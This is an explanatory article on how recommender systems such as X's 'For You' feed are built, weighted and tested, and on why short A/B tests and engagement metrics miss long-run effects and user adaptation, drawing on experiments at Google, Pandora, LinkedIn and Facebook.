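# Long-run effects and user adaptation that recommender systems leave out, and who is responsible for the harm

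## How a recommender system is built, tuned and tested

A recommender system is software that uses predicted scores to select and order the posts, videos, songs, films, adverts or products each user sees. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, but social media companies made the technique central only in the 2010s, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The main feeds of Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) now depend on recommender systems. Meta, which owns Facebook, ranks a separate feed for each of more than 2 billion users.

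A recommender system needs a measurable target, called the stated metric, which a company tells a team to raise or engineers program a system to raise. It is usually some form of engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent, which the company can measure within seconds or days. Users change more slowly as they form habits, tire of a subject, learn which buttons alter their feed, or leave. Whether a company notices these changes, and who is responsible for them, depends a good deal on which parts of the system a computer fits to data and which parts people set by hand.

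### One recommendation, step by step

X offers the most detailed public view of a working recommender system. It publishes the code for its "For You" feed, and in August 2026 it added the weight given to each signal, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Other companies publish outlines that follow the same sequence.

The sequence starts with a fast, rough search, because no platform has time to examine every post for every user. X's documentation (2026) describes two sources. One holds recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other searches all other posts. It turns the user's history into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, does the same for each post, then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The posts with the largest totals go forward. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough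 of the August code, estimates the resulting pool at a few thousand posts. For Facebook's video tab, Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* describes a lightweight model that picks about 1,000 videos. Filters on X then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from blocked authors or contain muted words.

For each remaining post, a larger model then estimates how likely the user is to take various actions. X's May 2026 documentation lists 15, from liking and replying to muting the author and reporting the post. The August code has about sixty predictions, some continuous, such as the number of seconds the user will spend looking at the post. The model draws on what the user did before and on what similar users did with similar posts. X reports that it has removed every "hand-engineered feature", so engineers no longer write formulas for what makes a post relevant.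 In Facebook's 2010 system, by contrast, engineers decided that photos should count for more than text. X's model also scores each post separately, so the other posts in the pool don't affect its predictions.

These predictions are weak for any single case. In 2023, Narayanan put the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions are much better in aggregate, which is enough for sorting a few thousand posts.

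The system then has a set of probabilities for each post and needs one number to sort by. X uses a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u, i)

P(a | u, i) is the model's estimated probability that user u takes action a on post i. The weight wₐ is a constant in a configuration file, positive for actions such as a reply and negative for actions such as a report. Facebook's 2018 formula for "meaningful social interactions" was also built around weighted probabilities like these. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham (2023) says that most social platforms rank posts mainly by a weighted average of predicted engagement rates, with hundreds of smaller adjustments.

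X adjusts the scores after computing the sum. If one author has several posts in the pool, the first keeps its full score, the second 62.5% of it, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of theirs. X can move one little-seen post by an author with a small following up to about fifteenth place, which gives the post an audience and the system data about it. It also penalises posts that resemble one another too closely. The system selects 50 posts, runs a last check for spam, violence and other material that its rules exclude, and shows 35. Meta likewise removes posts or ranks them lower when its models predict they will be objectionable under its policies.

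Finally, the platform records what it showed and what the user did, and these records become training data for the next version of the model. People pay more attention to the top of a feed, so a click on the first post is weaker evidence of interest than a click on the sixth, and engineers have to correct for that. Some responses also affect ranking immediately. On Facebook, pressing "Show more" or "Show less" temporarily changes the ranking score of that post and similar ones, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*.

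### Two posts and three predicted actions

A calculation for two posts, A and B, using three of the actions that X predicts, shows how much the weights matter. In the August 2026 code, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply had a weight of 5. Tapping "not interested" had a weight of −43.2, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's December 2026 thread tracking X's releases. The probabilities in this calculation are invented.

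| Predicted action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.120 | 0.060 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.050 | 0.250 | 0.036 | 0.180 |
| Not interested | −43.2 | 0.003 | −0.130 | 0.002 | −0.086 |
| **Score** | | | **0.160** | | **0.154** |

Post A comes first. By December, X had moved the "not interested" weight in four steps to −55.72. Changing only that weight in the table lowers A's score to 0.123 and B's to 0.129, so B now comes first. The user, the posts and all six predictions are unchanged, and nobody has retrained the model.

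The order of A and B flips when the weight on "not interested" passes −50. A scores 0.05 higher on likes and replies together, but its chance of a "not interested" is 0.001 higher, so a weight of −50 cancels its lead. X's weight passed that point between late September, when it was −47.52, and mid-October, when it was −52.272. The first two changes each increased the size of the penalty by exactly 10%, which looks more like people adjusting the weight by hand than fitting it to data. Rules can also reverse the order. Under the August weights, if A had come from an account the user did not follow and B from one the user did, the 75% rule would have cut A's score to 0.120 and put B ahead.

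*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that these weights apply to the predicted chance that a particular viewer will like or report a post. The formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. A widely shared claim that one report cancels 468 likes misreads the weights as exchange rates, dividing the 234 in a report's weight of −234 by a like's weight of 0.5. Reports are very rare, so their predicted probabilities are tiny, and a small weight would leave them with no influence on the order.

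### The inner loop and the outer loop

Two kinds of adjustment are now in view. Training changes the numbers inside the model, usually called its parameters. Somebody, or something, also changes the weights, the rules and the design of the model itself. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe YouTube's ranking system as two nested problems of this sort. The inner loop fits the model to data:

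θ*(Φ) = arg min over θ of L(D; θ, Φ)

D is the log of past behaviour, θ stands for the model's parameters, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model's outputs match its training targets. Φ covers what was fixed before training began: the training method, the structure of the model, and the reward, which is the rule that turns a user's recorded actions into a target. The outer loop chooses Φ:

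Φ* = arg max over Φ of M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

M is what the company ultimately wants to raise, which the Google team calls its "north star" metrics, and G(Φ) ≤ C stands for limits such as the cost of training. X's weights belong to Φ, since training never changes them. YouTube's system is a little different because it combines signals largely in the reward, which is based on behaviour within a session. Its model learns from that reward to estimate the longer-term value of a ranking.

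The loops are separate because training needs a vast number of examples, each with an immediate answer, while M is noisy and takes days or weeks to arrive. Better results in training also may not improve M. As Wang and colleagues point out, a model can get better at predicting a badly chosen reward while users become less satisfied. The only way to find out whether a new version improves M is to try it on people.

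Companies test a change to a recommender system with an A/B test. The platform randomly assigns users to two groups, gives one the current version and the other the candidate, and later compares the groups' average results. Because assignment is random, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the change. In a 2018 Facebook experiment, which Cunningham summarises, a largely chronological feed lowered time spent by 3% after ten days and reduced the company's measure of social interactions by about 20%.

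Most effects are far smaller, and detecting them requires a large enough test. Suppose daily use varies between people with a standard deviation of 40 minutes. With 10,000 users in each group, the standard error of the difference is 40 × √(2/10,000), or about 0.57 minutes, so a true gain of 0.2 minutes is too small to distinguish from noise. With a million users in each group, the standard error falls to 0.057 minutes and the same gain is easy to detect. Large platforms can therefore tune their products in very small steps. They usually also set guardrails, which limit how far other metrics may move, and they run a few experiments for months or years to catch slower responses.

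The division of labour in a typical system looks like this:

| Step | What software does on its own | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Gather candidates | Searches and trims the pool for each request | Which sources to search and how many posts to keep |
| Predict actions | Estimates every probability | Which actions to predict, from what data, with what kind of model |
| Combine predictions | Multiplies and adds | The size and sign of each weight |
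| Apply rules | Filters, discounts and reorders posts | Which rules exist and where their thresholds lie |
| Log and retrain | Records responses and refits the parameters | What to record and what counts as a good outcome |
| Run an A/B test | Assigns users and computes differences | Which metrics count, the guardrails, the length of the test |
| Launch | Serves the new version to everyone | Whether the result justifies it |

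X documents one entry in the right-hand column from start to finish. For original posts between people who follow each other, it added 15 to the reply weight of 5. Such a post gains a lot if the model already expects a reply and very little otherwise. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, about Twitter's first code release in 2023, observed that platforms adjust their weights frequently and that Twitter's published file had already changed once.

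Software has begun to take over some of these decisions. Wang and colleagues gave part of the outer loop at YouTube to agents built on Gemini, Google's family of large language models. One agent runs every five minutes to propose changes, schedule training runs and score the results on logged data. Another runs once a day to pick candidates for live experiments and decide when to stop unpromising ones. An agent that specialises in rewards can search the logs for patterns, such as shared videos also getting more watch time, and write a new reward based on them. Several of the agents' changes have gone into production. *RecHarness* (2026) lists similar projects elsewhere, but warns that agents waste many costly trials when they are free to choose their own direction.

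At YouTube, people still write the agents' instructions, which rank the metrics by importance and set limits, such as allowing some other quantity to rise by at most 1%. But a program can now set the reward that the ranking model trains on, which used to be a researcher's decision.

### Why engagement became the usual metric

A platform may want advertising revenue, users who come back, or a reputation for being useful, but these aims are little help in ranking posts because nobody can trace next month's revenue to the choice of one post over another this morning. Narayanan explains that engagement is defined by what the user does from moment to moment, so every post in the feed produces some feedback, even if the user just scrolls past.

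There is an enormous amount of this feedback. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves records on more than half a million videos. The records arrive almost immediately and cost almost nothing to collect, because people create them by using the product. A survey has to interrupt people, and most will ignore it.

Engagement is also linked to revenue, because people who engage more tend to return, and people who return see more adverts. Cunningham, writing for the Integrity Institute, reports that users with engagement-ranked feeds typically show 1% to 9% more daily active use over the long term than users with chronological feeds, and spend 10% to 99% more time. Those ranges are wide, and the comparison is with feeds that are hardly ranked at all, so it does not show which kind of engagement to reward. Companies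 have changed which kind they reward. YouTube switched from clicks to watch time in 2012; clicks fell at first, but more users stayed in the long run.

According to Cunningham, executives care most about long-run retention and would give up a substantial amount of engagement to get it. But individual teams often receive targets for short-term engagement, mainly because it is easier to measure.

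## What it means for a long-run effect to be left out of the model

Users change, partly because of what a feed shows them, so the version of the feed that draws more clicks this week may not draw more next year. This is why it matters that teams have targets for this week's engagement while executives care about next year's. The user state is what a person brings to each session: their tastes, habits, trust, knowledge of how the system behaves, and willingness to return. A recommender system can change this state without anyone having planned it.

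### Splitting the effect of a change

Let π stand for the policy, the whole rule that decides what each user sees, including the trained model, the weights and the filters. Let s(t) be the user state in week t, and Y(t) the average outcome in that week, such as clicks. Two equations connect them:

Y(t) = f(π, s(t))

s(t+1) = g(s(t), π)

The function f describes what people in a given state do under a given policy, and g describes the state they are in when they return. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) calls f a measurement equation and g a state update. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2023) uses the same structure to study permanent changes to online platforms.

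Suppose a company switches permanently from version A to version B. Write s_A for the state that users would have reached by week t under A, and s_B for the state they reach under B. The total effect in that week is

f(B, s_B) − f(A, s_A) = [f(B, s_A) − f(A, s_A)] + [f(B, s_B) − f(B, s_A)]

The left-hand bracket compares the two versions on the same users, as A would have left them. This part, at fixed user state, is the whole effect on launch day because B has not yet changed anybody. The right-hand bracket holds version B fixed and changes the users' state. This part takes time to appear because it depends on users adapting.

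A short test mostly measures the part of the effect that occurs with the user's state held fixed. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Typical tests last between three days and three months, and many last two weeks or less. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, its average over a two-week test is only about 15% of the eventual effect.

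The short-run effect is the change in a metric after the switch but before the user state has responded, and the long-run effect is the change after it has responded. *Long-term causal effects via behavioral game theory* (2015) adds that the system should have stabilised by then. Its example is an auction house that raises its reserve price, earns more at first, and then earns less as bidders adapt or go elsewhere. If the system doesn't stabilise, any statement of a long-run effect needs to specify when the effect is measured.

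A model leaves out a long-run effect when the number used to choose between policies would be nearly the same if users had not changed since launch. "Model" here means a ranking formula, a training objective or the results of a test. For example, X's weighted sum includes the chance that a user replies to a post, but not the post's effect on that user's interest in returning next month. An effect missing from the formula can still influence the choice of weights if the people who set them consider it. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) contrasts a myopic system, which maximises only the immediate outcome of each choice, with one that explicitly accounts for how today's decisions change the users it will serve later.

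### A version that wins its test and loses the year

Suppose version A gets 1,000 visits a week, with one click per visit. Version B starts with the same number of visits and gets 1.1 clicks per visit, but it loses 1% of its visits every week. Counting the first week as week 0, B gets 1,100 × 0.99^t clicks in week t.

| Week | Part at fixed user state | Part through changed state | B minus A that week | B minus A so far |
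|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100 | 0 | +100 | +100 |
| 1 | +100 | −11 | +89 | +189 |
| 9 | +100 | −95 | +5 | +518 |
| 10 | +100 | −105 | −5 | +513 |
| 20 | +100 | −200 | −100 | −70 |
| 51 | +100 | −441 | −341 | −7,226 |

B's weekly clicks fall below A's in week 10, but its early lead keeps its running total ahead through week 20, when B has 20,030 clicks to A's 20,000. After 21 weeks B has 20,930 to A's 21,000. A two-week test shows B ahead by 9.5%, so the company launches it. Over the full year B gets 14% fewer clicks than A would have.

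Visits in week 1 are 1% lower under B, which could warn the company, but only if it tracks visits and has enough users in the test to tell 1% from noise. Even then, it could underestimate the loss. Tran and colleagues point out that forecasts built on past data assume users will keep behaving as they did under the old version. A company relying on such a forecast would expect a permanent 1% loss and miss the further 1% that B loses every week after that.

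Most of the experts Sigerson and colleagues brought together thought that reversals like this one are rare. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the launch decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months 95% of the time, and Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find a statistically significant result that later became significant in the opposite direction. This is good evidence about the first two months but weaker evidence about the rest of the year. In week 8 of the example, B still leads by 1.5%, so the example would count among the agreements. Teams also tend to stop tests with very large effects early, which makes the long tests an unrepresentative sample, and the experts agreed that systematic public evidence is scarce. The reversals they knew of were concentrated in changes to content quality or relevance, aggressive charging in games, and pricing.

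### Three causes, three repairs

A model may leave out an effect because its horizon, the period over which outcomes count, is too short. Facebook once kept a random group of users on a version with fewer of its quality terms, which push down clickbait and pages full of adverts. After one month, these users were more active by most metrics, with about 0.4% more impressions. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. Facebook was measuring the right thing, but a one-month test would have been misleading. The fix is to count outcomes for longer, or to find an early measurement that predicts the later ones.

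Planning over a longer horizon can greatly change what a system recommends, and can leave some users worse off. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, who leave at the first recommendation they dislike. One category of content pleases about 80% of both types. The other pleases 95% of one type and 10% of the other, or 52.5% on average. A myopic system always picks the 80% category, and users like 4.01 items on average before leaving. Always picking the other category raises that average to 9.55. The whole gain comes from the type that prefers this category, who like 19 items each on average. The other half of users like about a tenth of an item on average, down from about four.

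Extending a model's time horizon doesn't help if nobody measures the outcome. Suppose a video feed leads some viewers to sleep less. Ten years of watch-time data would not record this as a loss, and might record it as a gain. The company would have to collect another kind of data, usually by surveying people, and small effects are hard to detect this way. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A company needs about 6,300 survey answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01.

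In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. Even with two equal groups, a survey of that size would probably miss an effect below about 0.018 standard deviations. An effect that small could still matter across two billion people. Cunningham and colleagues warn against reading such null results as proof that platforms have no effect.

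The remaining cause is that the system has no representation of the user's state. As Dean and colleagues explain, a standard recommender treats its embeddings of viewers and items as fixed. It estimates a person's tastes as if its recommendations could not change them.

Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues at Google built a simple model of this problem in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019). The system can recommend "Chocolate" or "Kale", and Chocolate is more immediately appealing. Each Kale raises the user's running impression of the system by 1, each Chocolate lowers it by 1, and older impressions gradually fade. Satisfaction, a number between 0 and 1 that the system cannot observe, rises with this impression along an S-shaped curve. Expected engagement is satisfaction multiplied by the item's appeal, so Chocolate gets more engagement than Kale at any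 fixed level of satisfaction.

In an invented example, Chocolate has an appeal of 2 and Kale an appeal of 1, 90% of the old impression carries over at each step, and satisfaction starts at 0.5. On the first recommendation, engagement is 1.0 for Chocolate and 0.5 for Kale. With a moderately steep curve, recommending only Chocolate lowers satisfaction to about 0.08 and engagement to 0.15, while recommending only Kale raises engagement to 0.92. The best policy recommends Kale to dissatisfied users and Chocolate to those whose satisfaction is above a certain level.

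A long A/B test would show the damage from an all-Chocolate feed, and a person could then change the weights. The ranking model still couldn't identify which viewers were losing patience. To do that, it would need to estimate each user's hidden state from past behaviour and learn how recommendations change it. Mladenov and colleagues warn that this is hard, because the later effect of any single recommendation is tiny compared with the immediate differences between items, and the consequences may unfold over tens of thousands of recommendations.

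### Problems that look similar

Goodhart's law is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. Neither form requires users to change. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team chosen by height alone, which is a poor team from the moment it is chosen.

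In an online equivalent, a bug in a Microsoft test showed people a blank page, and page impressions rose sharply because people kept refreshing it. Impressions were a bad measure within minutes, whereas in the example of A and B, clicks may be exactly what the company wants and the two-week test still picks the wrong version. One can tell the two problems apart by imagining that users stay as they are now. If the metric and the goal still diverge, the metric is wrong, and a longer test of the same metric will not help. Clickbait probably has both problems, because the click overstates the reader's current interest and the disappointment makes that reader less trusting later.

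Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, provide an equation that separates two more lookalikes. They write the average metric in period t as

μ(t) = α + β(t) + [τ + δ(t)] × I

where I is 1 for users on the new version and 0 for the rest. The constant α is a baseline. The term β(t) is ordinary drift in the world, such as everyone watching more football during a World Cup. It affects both groups, so a comparison between them removes it. The term τ is the immediate effect of the new version, and δ(t) is user learning, the gradual change in people's response as they gain experience of it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) draws a similar line for training data. It reserves the term auto-induced distributional shift for changes in the data that the system's own outputs cause.

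Novelty effects are a form of user adaptation and belong to δ(t), but they usually end quickly. Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on its msn.com home page with one that opened the Mail app, and clicks on the button rose by 28%. The gain shrank day by day, and Microsoft stopped the test early. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that people had clicked out of confusion and then learned what the button did. When a novelty effect fades within the test, the later days show the lasting effect and nothing is left out. But two weeks of data may not be enough to distinguish a novelty effect from another kind of decline. B's lead in the example falls from 100 to 89 clicks, which could be a novelty effect wearing off toward a stable gain of 80.

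Harm to people who do not use the product is a separate case because it does not pass through the user state, so even a perfect forecast of every user's behaviour would omit it. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, list this limitation separately from slow changes in behaviour, noting that a test that randomises users cannot capture effects on advertisers or publishers. Detecting those effects requires measuring other people or randomising something other than users.

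### Users who change for the better, and users who leave

The definition allows the effect through the changed state to be positive. Dean and colleagues give a small model of boredom in which a viewer's attention span halves at each step and then grows by the quality of the video. Watch time is quality multiplied by attention. With quality fixed at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. Raising quality by 10% immediately raises watch time by 10%, to 2.2. Attention then grows too, and watch time settles at 2.42, a total gain of 21%, so a short test would measure less than half of the benefit.

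In real products, a short test can lead a company to reject a good change. When Facebook began sending only the most relevant notifications, people spent less time on the site at first, but after a year they were spending more than the comparison group. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy", watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had passed that of a holdout group kept on the old ranking. Both cases come from company accounts, which may favour stories in which doing the right thing also benefited the company, so they show that such effects occur but not how often.

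A listener may come to love jazz because a music service kept recommending it. This is a preference shift, a change in what someone wants that the system's choices caused. It is a long-run effect if the listener would not have found jazz anyway, and a ranking model that treats tastes as fixed leaves it out. Whether the shift is a gain depends on the outcome being measured. Hours of listening may rise, and so may the listener's enjoyment. If the outcome is how well the music fits the listener's tastes, someone has to decide whether to use the old tastes or the new ones, because the equations don't determine which.

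Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, ran an experiment similar to the jazz case. They recruited 110 people in Southern Europe who did not know or particularly like electronic music, observed them for four weeks, sent everyone a mix of it each weekday for the next four, and then waited another four. Questionnaires showed that participants became more open to the genre. The researchers randomized only whether a person's mixes were more or less diverse, so the experiment is a stronger test of diversity than of recommendation itself. The participants were also paid to listen. Even so, the experiment found a change in attitude that play counts alone would not have revealed.

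A user who leaves satisfied is harder to classify. Someone who finds a job through a careers site, or learns enough from cooking videos to stop needing them, becomes less willing to return, and a metric of weekly visits can't distinguish them from someone who leaves in disgust. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people worked harder to complete the same tasks, gradually lost confidence and came back less often because the service had failed them. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models a case in which leaving can benefit the user. The user's opinions drift under the influence of recommendations, and they click less and less until they stop. If they care enough about keeping their original opinions, they end up better off than if they had kept clicking.

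The same departure can therefore be a loss to the platform and a gain to the user. The definition allows for this only if whoever applies it first says whose outcome Y is. In the example of A and B, the falling visits prove that B reduces the company's clicks, but not that B harms anyone.

### The alignment argument and the evidence

Vendrov and Nixon (2019) argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an essay for the effective altruism movement, that major recommender systems optimise for metrics that are easy to measure but "only weakly correlated with what users care about". Thousands of engineers and a large share of the world's computing power go into raising those metrics, they wrote, and the result is highly addictive software with side effects that are hard to measure, including damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation.

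Vendrov and Nixon described this as a problem of alignment. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) explains alignment as getting an AI system to act on the intentions of its designers and users when nobody can specify the right action for every case. For Vendrov and Nixon, a better-aligned recommender would serve what people would want with more information and more time to think, take less effort for them to supervise, and carry less risk of strong unwanted effects. In the terms used above, their argument combines two faults. A weak correlation between clicks and what people value is a fault in the metric from the start, while addiction and radicalisation would be changes in the user state.

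To estimate the scale, they added up the time people spent on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, which came to about 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million years of human time every year. If aligned systems made that time 1% better, the gain would be a million years of healthy life a year. The 1% is an assumption, and Vendrov said he had very low confidence that the essay's numbers meant anything.

In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah went through the four sources behind the list of harms. Two were news articles, one was a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and one was about phones and gave no reason to blame recommender systems in particular. On 18 October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note to the essay conceding that the evidence for concrete harms directly attributable to recommender systems was "quite weak and speculative". They maintained that their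 main argument did not strongly depend on this evidence, because it rested on what people could learn from the work about aligning more advanced AI.

An engineer on Netflix's recommender raised a different problem by asking whether Netflix should conclude that people truly wanted to leave if recommendations based on what they say they want led more of them to unsubscribe. The engineer also argued that a company funded by subscriptions has a reason to give people what they will pay for. It does, but a subscription payment is still a measure of behaviour, and it doesn't show whether a customer is satisfied or has formed a habit.

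Shah's broader objection was that without a specific problem to solve, nobody can be confident whether a change to a recommender system will help or harm. The Facebook and YouTube cases partly support this, because in each of them even the sign of the early result was misleading. But they also show that a company can tell whether a particular effect is positive or negative if it measures the right outcome for long enough.

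## How users adapt, and how the adaptation is measured

Running an A/B test for longer does not by itself show how users have changed, because the difference between the groups still combines the immediate effect of version B with the effect of users adapting to it. The adaptation effect is often much smaller than the immediate one, and measuring it requires a specially designed experiment.

People may adapt through user learning or strategic use. User learning is gradual and often unintended. For example, someone who clicks on a few poor adverts may stop looking at the spot where adverts appear. Strategic use is deliberate, as when someone skips a video they would enjoy because they don't want twenty more like it tomorrow. Most of the evidence on learning comes from adverts, because a company can add or remove them in known amounts and has a financial reason to measure their effect accurately.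 The evidence on strategic use is thinner and comes mainly from mathematical models, a laboratory experiment and people's own accounts.

### Same page, different history

Google's search advertising team wanted to know whether the adverts people see today change how willing they are to click on adverts later. The team calls a fall in that willingness "ads blindness" and a rise "ads sightedness". A long A/B test does not isolate this change, because the gap between the groups also moves when the season or other system updates alter the new version's immediate effect. These variations can be larger than the effect of everything users have learned, and Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to correct for them with statistical models.

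Engineers can measure how users adapt by comparing people who see the same version but have different histories. One way is to add a post-period to an A/B test. Both groups start on version A, so that engineers can check that they behave alike. For the next few months, one group gets B while the other stays on A. Then everyone gets A again. Any difference that remains must come from the earlier months, because the two groups now get the same treatment.

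A post-period produces results only after the test is over, so the team added a comparison it could make every day. A large pool of users normally gets A. Each day the system draws a new random sample from the pool and shows it B for that day only. Engineers compare this sample with the group that has been on B since the start. Both groups see B that day, but only the long-running group has much experience of it. Google randomised cookies, the small files that identify a browser, so the team called this the cookie–cookie-day comparison.

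An invented example shows how the comparisons relate. Suppose B shows more adverts than A, and these are the advert clicks per 1,000 searches after three months:

| | Sees A today | Sees B today |
|---|---|---|
| Has been on A | 100 | 150 |
| Has been on B | 90 | 135 |

An ordinary A/B test showed a 50% gain on its first day (150 against 100) and now shows a 35% gain (135 against 100). The post-period comparison (90 against 100) and the daily comparison (135 against 150) both show that experience of B has made people 10% less willing to click.

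In the earlier notation, the daily comparison measures f(B, s_B) − f(B, s_A), the part of the effect of switching versions that comes from the change in user state. The post-period measures f(A, s_B) − f(A, s_A), the effect of the same change under the old version. The two agree in percentage terms here only because the example assumes that people became equally wary of both pages. If they had instead learned to ignore a position that exists only on page B, the post-period would show no effect.

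Hohnhold and colleagues used the daily comparison to follow ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts. In each case, people's willingness to click moved quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly along an exponential curve:

U(t) = U∞ × (1 − e^(−kt))

U(t) is the learned change after t days, U∞ is the eventual change, and k sets how fast people adapt. Some of the ten changes made people more willing to click and others less, but a single value of k fitted them all reasonably well, so engineers can estimate the end point before users reach it. If half of the adaptation takes 40 days, 79% of it happens within 90 days, so a fall of 3% measured at 90 days implies an eventual fall of about 3.8%.

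A typical study in Hohnhold and O'Brien's *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) took about three months to produce a single data point, which left the team with what it called "extremely small data at Google". The team used its few results to build simple models that predict users' learning from early measurements. It found that this learning depended on the quality of the adverts people had previously seen or clicked on, both the relevance of the advert and the quality of the page it led to. The effects of changing the look of the results page were much harder to predict.

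Google acted on these findings in 2011 by changing its advert auction to put more weight on how satisfied people were after clicking. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which the team reports was good for both users and the business. The team was judging its own work, but a company that depends on advertising would be unlikely to make such a cut on evidence it did not trust. People who rarely delete their cookies may also be unusual, which could create a false learning effect. Hohnhold and colleagues think this unlikely, since it would not explain why advert quality predicts the results so well.

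Personalised feeds complicate both designs. In the post-period of a recommender test, both groups get the same algorithm, but it has several months of different data on each group, so their feeds may still differ. A remaining gap could come from changes in the users, from the stored data, or from both. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) tracked listening for about two and a half months after a Spotify experiment with personalised podcast recommendations and found that the experiment's large effects quickly shrank and in some cases disappeared. The recommendations changed what people played while they were on the screen, but the brief exposure did not noticeably change what people looked for on their own or what the system later recommended.

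### Adding and removing adverts

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much longer experiment by Pandora, an American internet radio service. From June 2014 to April 2016, Pandora varied the number of adverts played to almost 35 million listeners. Nine groups were scheduled to have three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of one, one and a half or two adverts in each break. The heaviest schedule called for four times as many adverts as the lightest but delivered 84% more (5.0 an hour against 2.7), because Pandora did not always have an advert to play and changed the schedule only in its mobile apps.

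On Pandora, one extra advert an hour reduced listening in the final month of the experiment by 2.1%. Goli and colleagues also report an elasticity, the percentage change in listening for each 1% increase in adverts. It began at about −0.02 and ended at −0.07, so a test lasting a month or two would have found about a third of the eventual sensitivity. The difference in listening between the groups kept growing for most of a year and settled only after 12 to 15 months. Pandora phased in the new advert schedules over six weeks, but the elasticity is based on the adverts people actually received, so the slow start does not by itself explain the low early figure.

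Only about 18% of the decline came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. Another 42% came from people listening on fewer days, and 40% from people who did not listen at all that month. Most of the decline therefore came from people returning less often or not at all, which a short test has little time to observe. Goli and colleagues suggest that people need time to notice a modest increase in adverts, and that listening is partly a habit that weakens as people listen less.

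Even among the same listeners, some responses take longer to stabilise than others, so how long to wait before measuring depends on the outcome. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months. Listening again took more than a year to stabilise, but purchases of the advert-free subscription stabilised in less than six months.

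The service's ordinary records could not have replaced the first experiment. Advertisers pay to reach particular ages and cities, so people who hear more adverts differ in other ways from those who hear fewer. When Goli and colleagues analysed their data without using the random assignment, they often got the size of the effect wrong and sometimes its direction. Some of these analyses suggested that more adverts would reduce subscriptions, when they actually increased them.

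LinkedIn adapted Google's daily comparison for its feed. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) varied the minimum gap between adverts from three to nine, where six was normal. About a million members stayed on each setting. A pool of about 50 million had the normal gap but got an altered one with a probability of 0.42%. Because people log in to LinkedIn, the researchers could follow accounts instead of cookies.

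After three months, people who had seen more adverts had become less willing to click on them, but this learned effect was much smaller than the immediate one. There was no measurable learned effect on the total number of interactions with ordinary posts, but there was one on the number of people interacting. Daily users dominate the total, and they adapted early. Their click rate on adverts initially moved two to three times as far as that of members who had not visited in the past month, then stayed fairly flat. The infrequent visitors gradually caught up. Someone who opens the app once a month has only about three chances to learn in a three-month test, and most of the learned effects were still growing when Yan and colleagues reported their results.

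Facebook has run the longest comparison. Since 2013 it has shown almost no adverts to a random group of users, 0.5% of the total by 2022, from the day they sign up. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, some from this group and some who saw adverts as usual. They offered each person a random sum, between $5 and $100 in the United States, to stop using Facebook for a month. Each choice had a 2% chance of being carried out, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

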